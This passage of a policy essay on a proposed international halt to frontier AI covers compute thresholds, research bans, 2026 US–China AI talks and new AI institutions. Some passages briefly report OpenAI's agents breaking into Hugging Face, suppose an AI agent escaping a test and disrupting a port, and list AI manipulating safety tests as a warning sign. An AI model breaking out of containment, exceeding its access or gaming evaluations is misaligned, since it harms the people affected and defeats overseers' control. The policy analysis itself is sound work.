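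A run four times as large would be illegal unless the technical body granted an exemption, as it could for medical technology or self-driving cars. The company would also break the rules if it later used another 2 × 10²³ operations to improve the finished model. A university whose run used 5 × 10²¹ operations would not have to report it.

### Chips and countries outside the agreement

Within 120 days, members would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would trace chips much as they would under Plan A. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so it would be hard to train a forbidden model on a group of chips small enough to go unregistered. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, because in Scher and colleagues' own timetable, authorities register the largest data centres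 on the first day and groups of 100 chips by day 100, but do not reach the smallest groups until the second year.

A halt in only one or two countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The draft therefore puts heavy pressure on countries to join. It bars members from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. Those countries could still rent chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would monitor their use. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates membership. It could instead accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

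If sanctions failed and a country still seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain the attack publicly, keep it proportionate and stop once the danger had passed. Other members promise not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind a country outside the agreement, and the threat would not be very credible against one with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence, which the UN Charter grants "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments would not accept that training an AI model is an armed attack. The council would review each attack, but its consensus rule would let the United States or China veto a finding against itself.

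A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its registered chips and its chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the other members could still attack.

### How fast a fixed limit loses force

Better training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations (FLOP), so a fixed limit on FLOP gradually permits more capable AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of ability, based on their results in 38 tests. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Better methods alone would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year, more than half the rate at which the leading models were improving (0.55 units a year).

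Anthropic's chief science officer has since published figures consistent with this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were more capable than all earlier models. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better methods. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside regulation because of a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The company now recommends regulating developers from 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

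If methods become g times more efficient each year, then after t years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what would take 10²⁴ × gᵗ FLOP today. It matches what 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today when gᵗ = 100, which happens after t = ln 100 / ln g years.

| Yearly gain from better methods (g) | Years until a legal run matches a present run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 11 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 |
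| 50 | 1.2 |

Scher and colleagues assume an older estimate of a threefold gain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain to a 50-fold gain. With a sixfold gain, companies could legally train a model as good as a current 10²⁶ model in a little over two and a half years. Outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needed. If Claude had needed 10²⁷, the limit would have held for about 15 months longer.

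The limit is probably already less restrictive than when the draft appeared. At the sixfold rate, 10²⁴ FLOP now achieves what then took about 6 × 10²⁴, which is twice what DeepSeek-V3 needed. Unregistered chips would also become more dangerous. In just over two and a half years, 16 H100s could do in a week what now takes them two years. To prevent that, governments would have to register groups of three chips after one year and single chips after two, which would bring them close to monitoring powerful gaming computers.

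The real decline may be slower, because many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a method that makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient but a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test for this.

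On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's very best models probably took more than 10²⁶. If so, inspectors would have more time, but at sixfold a year, even three times as much compute would give them only about seven more months.

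### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem, so their draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions would cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and allow the rest under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

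A long halt depends more on this ban than on the training limit. The halt could last 25 years only if gains from better methods stayed below about 20% a year. Governments could also keep lowering the training limit, but only until it began to affect ordinary computers.

The ban would be much harder to enforce than the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work, and governments could pay them to do something else, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Unlike a physicist with a bomb design, who still needs uranium, someone with an idea for better training can test it on a few legal chips. Such tests might not show whether the idea works in large runs, which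 would slow progress somewhat.

The forbidden research would also be difficult to define. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to do this for a different purpose, limiting the compute that companies use to improve AI. They found the boundaries too fuzzy for a perfect definition, and preferred to include some harmless work rather than miss work that matters. They could leave out research that uses little compute, but MIRI's draft has to cover it, because a discovery made with little compute could undermine the whole agreement.

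AI now does part of this research itself. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they judged that existing models could not do much to advance AI, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about how companies used finished models. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A company could therefore tell inspectors that its chips were serving customers while its AI agents used them to look for better training methods. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can do much of the research, an agreement would also have to control how companies use models, which would be more invasive. A draft written today would probably need such controls.

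### Jobs and decisions during a halt

An insurer could still replace its claims handlers during a halt, because AI that can do their work already exists. Suppose present AI could do 30% of a country's office work, and firms have so far given it 5%. Firms could still transfer the other 25% during the halt. They could also train small models for particular jobs and build robots for specific tasks, both of which the draft encourages. Gradual disempowerment could continue, and governments would still need separate rules on severance, on taxing AI income, and on which decisions a person must make.

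A halt would still make these rules easier to write. Negotiators would know roughly what AI could do in five years' time, and a country that protected its workers would have less reason to fear falling behind a rival with much better AI.

The draft has no end date, and the accompanying paper only suggests when development might resume. Researchers would need a multi-year record of solving AI safety problems and broad agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single development project that the whole world could monitor. Leaders might also require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. The United States and China would both have to agree to lift the limits, so either could insist on protection for workers first.

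### Costs and the length of the halt

Scher and colleagues concede that the halt would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt the AI industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. They also think banning research is a bad idea in most fields. Governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but Scher and colleagues expect the alternative to be worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world.

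The halt might also collapse. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders who feared a covert project might eventually abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. The AI Futures Project favours a short pause partly because agreements break down. But the risk of collapse does not necessarily make a short halt better. Suppose an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, and that there is a 40% chance that making superintelligence safe takes five years, a 30% chance that it takes 15 years, and a 30% chance that it takes 40 years. A halt that must end after five years then has a 31% chance of lasting until superintelligence can be made safe, compared with 49% for a halt with no fixed end. The longer halt could still be the worse choice if a collapse led to a sudden race that a planned ending would have avoided.

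The main disagreement with Plan A is over who should do the safety research. Kokotajlo would leave most of it to expert-level AI. Scher and colleagues reply that the first such systems may not be good enough, that more capable ones would be more dangerous, and that nobody could be confident that either kind was really trying to help. A halt would waste years of useful AI work if people can keep expert-level AI under control, but if they can't, Plan A would create the danger it is meant to prevent.

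Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept a halt soon, so they also describe smaller steps towards one. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders would publicly promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. In later steps, the two countries would tell each other about their large data centres and give notice of major training runs.

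## The US–China talks of 2026 and the obstacles to a deal

Plan A and MIRI's draft both begin with a deal between the United States and China. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and what they agreed to is some evidence of what the two governments will accept. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they did not agree to limit chips, models or robots.

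### Beijing in May

Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). On AI, the leaders agreed only that their governments would talk. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, announced the dialogue on 19 May. Bessent had already mentioned it, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

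Neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology, though it was one of the most important issues between the two countries, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Four months later, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the governments had signed nothing on guardrails and that AI chips Washington had licensed for sale to China had not shipped.

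### Washington in September

Officials planned a round of the dialogue for mid-September. It would be the first official US–China meeting of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, according to Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026). Xi then came to Washington for a state visit that ended on 25 September.

Before the talks, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes these remarks as the first time the two leaders jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

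The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes both passages from the American fact sheet. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), is almost the same. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, went a little further, saying the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

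The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term SI instead of AI, but Xinhua's list uses AI throughout. In a treaty, a ban on "unsafe SI" might cover any unsafe AI program, following the American usage, or only unsafe superintelligence, the usual meaning of SI.

Neither description defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, logogram recommends a voluntary channel for technical information about malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, and misuse by criminals or terrorists. The two sides would use it regularly between emergencies so that it would work during one.

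Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and shuts down part of a Chinese port. Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect the United States to report 80% of accidents within an hour, but also to send the same message after 20% of attacks, as a cover story. A report would then raise their estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to 80%, and silence would lower it to 20%. The channel could therefore increase mistaken suspicion if the American government stayed silent only because the company had not noticed the escape. Technical evidence, such as the addresses of the computers involved, would help more than an assurance, because Chinese engineers could check it.

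Each government also needs someone responsible for answering the other's messages. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least nine American agencies and departments with some role in governing advanced AI, but none is clearly in charge of testing models or of talks with China. Responsibility in China is similarly divided.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

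### Shenzhen in November

Three days before the leaders met again, the US Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule on AI chips. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. For example, a company in Beijing could train a model on 10,000 Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any.

The new rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify the end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Data centres and chip exporters must also check who owns or controls their customers. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there are especially likely to pass chips on. Johnson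 (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get a licence. The department skipped the usual period of public comment. ABC News says the rule took effect at once, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the date as 19 November, the day of the summit.

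Trump has also treated chip controls as adjustable for the sake of relations with China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on sales to the company to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. This gives China some reason to think it can bargain over the controls, and members of Congress who want strict enforcement some reason to worry.

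The summit lasted about an hour. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails on superintelligence but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also said that day that he would not allow strong regulation. Bessent added the understanding on military decisions the next day. The disputes over chips and China's supply of rare earths, metals used in electronics and motors, remained unresolved.

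Trump and Xi intend to attend the G20 summit in Miami in December. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chips and could build trust first.

### Jobs at the three summits

None of the outcomes the governments announced concerns jobs lost to AI or the income AI produces. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presents the May agreements as a success for American workers, but the workers in question are those who gain from trade. Ng lists the results of the first two meetings as new trade and investment bodies, a tariff framework, a longer trade truce and better communication about AI risks. The eight outcomes Xinhua lists for September range from Iran's nuclear programme to two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta.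 In Shenzhen, Trump asked Xi to do more for American farmers.

Leaders may have discussed AI and employment in private. The dialogue's stated subject, "risks and benefits", is broad enough to include employment, so either government could put it on the agenda without a new agreement.

### Fear of the rival and fear of AI

Each government sees the other's progress as a danger. Trump said in August that the United States was ahead of China in AI "by a lot", according to The Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). But Chinese state media and commentators thought Trump wanted to discuss AI because he feared China was gaining the advantage. Asia Times (2026) reports that they also expected Washington to tighten its controls further, which it did in November.

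Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) calls the Chinese "inherently sceptical of US risk-reduction proposals". China has not offered many of its own. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, complains that China has yet to publish a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape many of the topics. This probably makes China more suspicious of them.

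Fear of AI itself encourages countries to slow down, but it has to be very strong to outweigh fear of the rival. Suppose that in the two-country example a lone racer gains a decisive advantage worth 10, the country left behind gets −5, and racing does damage c to any country that races. If the rival goes slowly, a country gets 3 by going slowly and 10 − c by racing. If the rival races, it gets −5 by going slowly and 2 − c by racing. In both cases, going slowly is better only when c is more than 7. In the original version, where a lone racer got 4 and the other country got 1, any c above 1 was enough. A government that thinks AI will settle the rivalry therefore needs far more evidence of danger before it slows down.

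### Chips against robots

The United States leads in compute and China leads in robots, so a limit on only one of them would preserve the lead of the country that is ahead in it. China also accounts for almost 30% of the world's manufacturing output, compared with about 17% for the United States, so it can put new robots to work in more factories.

One possible answer is to let both countries add the same number of machines each year. Suppose the United States has 10 million AI chips and China has 1 million, the ratio Plan A assumes before its deal. If each adds 2 million a year, the American lead falls from ten times to about 1.8 times in five years. China has about 2 million factory robots and the United States about 400,000. If each adds 300,000 a year, the Chinese lead falls from five times to about 1.8 times over the same period.

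The rule treats both countries alike, but the United States would give up the larger lead. It might also struggle to use its robot quota, since American factories installed fewer than 40,000 robots in 2025. To use its compute quota, China would need American chips or much better chip factories of its own.

Each country can already hold the other back. The United States restricts chips, and China makes about 90% of the rare-earth magnets that go into most robot motors. In autumn 2025, China suspended new controls on rare earths for a year, and in exchange the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of Chinese companies. This exchange is probably the best recent evidence that the two governments can bargain over technology. It was easy to check because companies on each side knew within weeks whether their orders were arriving. Neither government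 would have such a signal to show whether the other was keeping a promise to train smaller models.

### Inspection and secrets

An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also learn who its customers are, how its network works and where its security is weak. The most valuable secret is the AI model itself, which, unlike a missile at an inspected base, is small enough for an inspector to carry away. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fills one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

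Both governments have reasons to suspect spying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts to copy its models' abilities. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their spies had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover.

Secrecy has narrowed agreements before. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all nuclear tests. By 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to tell underground tests from earthquakes, and the Soviets would accept only three. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It still allowed underground tests, which continued for almost thirty years.

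A first agreement on AI might be limited in the same way to large data centres, which satellites can see, and leave out software research, where a party could most easily cheat.

The American chip rule could help inspectors, although that is not its purpose, because data centres that identify their customers are collecting much of the information inspectors would need. One Senate bill would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure nobody diverts them. The United States now gathers these records for use against China. A deal would have to give China comparable records on American data centres, and Congress has shown no sign of wanting that.

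### American politics

During the autumn, Trump moved from wanting to leave AI exactly as it was to accepting some minimum guardrails. But he still rejects "robust regulation", and it is difficult for the United States to ask China for a limit that American companies do not face. Since 2023, China has required companies to register and test public chatbots. Many of those tests concern political content, so they would be of little use in a treaty about loss of control.

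If American negotiators agreed to a treaty, it would need the support of two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 voted. A president whose party held 47 seats would then need 20 votes from the other side, even if everyone in the president's party voted in favour. The Senate approved New START in 2010 by 71 votes to 26, only six more than the 65 needed. In 1999 it rejected the test ban treaty, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against.

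Negotiators could avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. In 1972 Congress approved a five-year limit on American and Soviet missile launchers by a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each chamber. But a new president can end such an agreement, as presidents have ended treaties. Jimmy Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by senators who objected. Trump withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

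China therefore has reason not to give up anything permanent in return for an American promise. It could insist on small exchanges, such as six months of inspections for six months of chip deliveries. The United States would have the opposite worry, because it cannot take back chips it has already delivered.

Companies have different interests in a deal. A limit on compute would reduce Nvidia's sales, and in 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called American chip controls a failure because they had helped Chinese competitors. The same limit might help the AI developer with the best model by making it harder to overtake. Investors and executives opposed to strict AI rules, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put well over $100 million into a political fund, Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called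 publicly for "pacing the frontier", at first within companies and eventually with China.

Rules on jobs would divide companies differently, because Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic all profit when employers buy AI labour. A levy on employers that replaced staff with AI would reduce sales at all three.

### AI and jobs in the two countries

China's government promotes the transition more directly than the US government does, but also gives workers more protection from dismissal. In August 2025 its State Council published the "AI Plus" plan, which sets a target of more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan also instructs officials to assess the risks to employment and to steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 promises that AI will complement workers and relies mainly on training and better data.

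| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main approach | National targets for the use of AI | Private investment and fewer rules |
| Response to job losses | Risk assessments, training, support for job-creating uses | Training, tax-free help from employers with its cost, a research centre on AI and work |
| Dismissal when AI takes over a job | Often unlawful unless the employer first offers reasonable alternatives | Usually lawful, with 60 days' notice for large layoffs |
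| Unemployment benefit | Up to 24 months, below the minimum wage | Usually up to 26 weeks, often about half of earlier pay up to a limit |

The Chinese rule on dismissal comes partly from a case that Beijing's labour authorities published as a model in December 2025. A company had automated its collection of map data and dismissed a man who did that work. Arbitrators found that the company had chosen to adopt AI, so it could not treat the change as an outside event that made his contract impossible to carry out. An employer that dismisses someone unlawfully can owe two months' pay for each year of service, twice the usual severance. But model cases guide Chinese arbitrators without binding them, and a company can still stop hiring.

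Neither country's unemployment benefits would last through a long transition. An American who earned $60,000 a year and received half of that for 26 weeks would get $15,000, or three months' pay. Many states pay less. A Chinese worker who earned 10,000 yuan a month and received 2,000 a month for two years would get 48,000 yuan, or almost five months' pay. Only about a third of employed people in China have unemployment insurance, and many rural migrant workers are among those without it.

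Job losses also carry different political risks in the two countries. American voters can remove a government that lets jobs disappear, while China's unelected leaders worry about unrest and already face high youth unemployment. But China's working-age population is shrinking, so robots may be welcome there in factories and care work even when office automation is not. In a treaty on jobs, China might therefore want to limit the replacement of graduates, while the United States might want to limit imports from automated Chinese factories.

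The two governments would also have trouble agreeing on figures. China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate in August 2023, after it reached a record 21.3%, and resumed months later with a new method that excluded students. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the American statistics agency hours after a weak jobs report. If an agreement's duties took effect when unemployment reached 8%, both governments would have a reason to keep the official rate just below that. Independent surveys or payroll records would be safer, though payroll records contain personal data that neither country would readily share.

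### Shared dangers

The two governments share an interest in preventing some harms from AI. In another statement, Tsinghua CISS warns that each could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack, and that AI could help small groups make biological weapons. Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument about AI that escapes human control. It admits that talks might seem "a fool's errand" when trust is so low, but sees signs of an opening for talks after the recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

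Enemies have made useful agreements before. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct link the next year and agreed on their first limits on nuclear tests soon afterwards. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin reached agreements on nuclear risks despite their divisions over Ukraine, Iran and trade, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

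The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, but it works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

### Wagman's warning signs and brakes

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact for countries that expect each other to cheat. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard, chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering. The Task Force's members, including the United States and China, review one another's laws and publish a list of countries with weak controls. Banks then check payments involving those countries more closely.

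Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development would slow or pause if those signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. They would then not have to negotiate a response during an emergency. The signs would include rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, unusual jumps in the use of compute, and development methods that make it harder for people to see what AI is doing. Wagman would not ask the governments to agree on surveillance, censorship or a permanent speed limit for AI.

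OpenAI's figures illustrate how such a brake might work. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose by about 3.3 percentage points a month between March and October, to 46%. If the limit were 60% and the trend continued, the agents would reach it about four months after October.

The pact would then have to settle which companies must stop when one reaches the limit. If only that company had to stop, the leader's rivals would catch up, so the United States would probably object. If every company had to stop, China would have to halt its own companies because of a San Francisco company's figure, and would stay behind for as long as the halt lasted. A compromise might stop the leader at once and let others continue only until they reached the same limit.

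A company could also manipulate the figure. If its agents completed 460 of 1,000 tasks, giving them 300 more that were far too hard would lower the success rate from 46% to about 35%, although the agents were just as capable. Evaluators would need to choose the tasks themselves and keep some of them secret from the companies.

Wagman accepts that verification cannot be perfect. He wants detection to be likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that keeping the pact makes sense. The two-country example has the same condition, and the required chance of detection there was 1/2 for a modest prize and 7/8 for a decisive one. The pact does not depend on goodwill, but each side must still believe the other's measurements. Wagman suggests that the independent evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies could provide part of the technical basis for this, but accepts that they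 would not solve the problem between rival states.

The brake would not directly protect jobs. AI that can do most office work might never try to deceive its testers or help anyone build a weapon, so employers could replace millions of people with it without any of the warning signs appearing.

### Why arms control is an imperfect guide

Governments can save money by giving up some nuclear weapons, but limiting AI could mean giving up income. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion over the ten years to 2034, or about $95 billion a year. If a limit on AI lowered American growth from 3% to 2% a year, an economy of $31 trillion would lose about $310 billion in the first year and be 9% smaller after ten years than without the limit. Governments, shareholders and many voters would have a reason to resist it.

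Nuclear powers also gain little from more warheads once they can destroy their enemies. But a lead in AI might help a country get further ahead, so neither side could easily say when its AI was advanced enough.

Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because the same equipment can produce vaccines and weapons. The 1972 convention banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

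The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives countries that forgo nuclear weapons a right to peaceful nuclear technology, under inspection. Inspectors can tell civilian use from weapons work fairly well, since most power stations run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5% and weapons usually need about 90%. AI has no such gap, because an agent that repairs an insurer's software can often find the weaknesses in a power company's software too.

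A similar bargain on AI might let Chinese companies buy or rent advanced American chips in data centres that inspectors could monitor. China would gain some of the growth, and the United States would learn how the chips were used. The November chip rule, by contrast, is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips anywhere. Wang Yi has said that fairness between the two countries means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). To meet that standard, the United States would have to give up part of its lead, and that would be safe only if China admitted inspectors.

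## Rival institutions and the countries outside the two leading powers

A deal between the United States and China would need an organisation to run it and would also affect many countries that had no part in the talks. In 2026 China founded an AI organisation without the United States, and the United States formed a group concerned with risks from China. The UN set up a forum the same year that is open to both countries but cannot bind them. Countries that sell office work abroad, such as the Philippines and India, may lose jobs before any of these bodies is ready to help.

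### China's AI organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Another eight, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). No G7 country has joined. India is also not among the members named in these reports, but Indonesia and South Africa are, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization was signed* (2026).

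China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. China was the first member to ratify it, and by then there were 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Казаков (2026) reports in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that Russia's government accepted the agreement twelve days later.

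The founding agreement commits WAICO to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO's planned work is mostly to spread the technology. 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, give the first priority as training and joint research for developing countries. The second is to match countries that want AI with suppliers and to promote "AI Plus" programmes like China's own, and the third is to support the UN. They add that membership will not unnecessarily limit any country's AI development or stop it from working with others.

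WAICO is more likely to speed up the transition than to regulate it. None of its stated aims mentions jobs. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) lists "shared benefits" among its principles, but in practice this seems to mean access to technology and training, not payments to people who lose work. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all the places were divided equally among the 37 members other than China, each would get about 27 a year.

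Members are supposed to act as sovereign equals, and the agreement sets out how they make decisions. Equality could mean one vote each, but the UN Charter is also based on sovereign equality and gives five states a veto.

An organisation founded to share a technology can later help to control it. The International Atomic Energy Agency began in 1957 largely to spread civilian nuclear power, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a much bigger inspection role a decade later. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists common technical standards among WAICO's functions, and inspectors would need such standards. But the nuclear agency had both superpowers as members from the start.

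### The American group and the UN

In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The declaration is non-binding, so its effect depends on what each government does under its own law, but it could be large. If one partner makes chips and another makes the machines that produce them, a buyer refused by both may have no other supplier.

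Countries that deal with both sides could have a difficult time. Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of WAICO and are also among the five countries where buyers of advanced American chips now need new licences. Nothing suggests that WAICO membership was the reason, but other governments may wonder whether they would lose access to one side's technology by joining the other side's organisation.

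A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), created the UN's two AI bodies: an annual dialogue between governments and a panel of 40 scientists, who serve as individuals and report on the evidence without prescribing policy. The panel's remit excludes military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by a large majority, over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

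In its first report, the United Nations' *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), the panel promises to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. If an agreement's duties began at some level of job loss, its parties would need an estimate of that loss that neither Washington nor Beijing produced, and an independent panel could provide one. The United States, which objected to the panel, could still reject the estimate.

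Some governments are trying to write rules without either leading power. Members of the Digital Cooperation Organization, a group based in Riyadh, began negotiating an AI treaty in February 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus positioned as EU gateway at DCO general assembly in Kuwait* (2026). Pakistan, which took over the presidency of the group's council that month, later helped found WAICO.

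| Body | United States | China | What it can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Outside | Founder and host | Duties under its founding agreement, with no promised limits on AI |
| Nine-government declaration | Member | Outside | Nothing, unless members change their own laws |
| UN dialogue | May attend | May attend | Nothing |
| UN scientific panel | No government seats | No government seats | Nothing |
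| Digital Cooperation Organization treaty | Outside | Outside | Whatever its parties ratify |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Member | Member | Trade commitments, with rulings on breaches |

Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The UN can offer one, but a forum that cannot bind its members will not protect anyone's job. Of the bodies in the table above, only the WTO includes both powers and holds them to binding rules, and those rules are about keeping markets open.

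### What service exporters stand to lose

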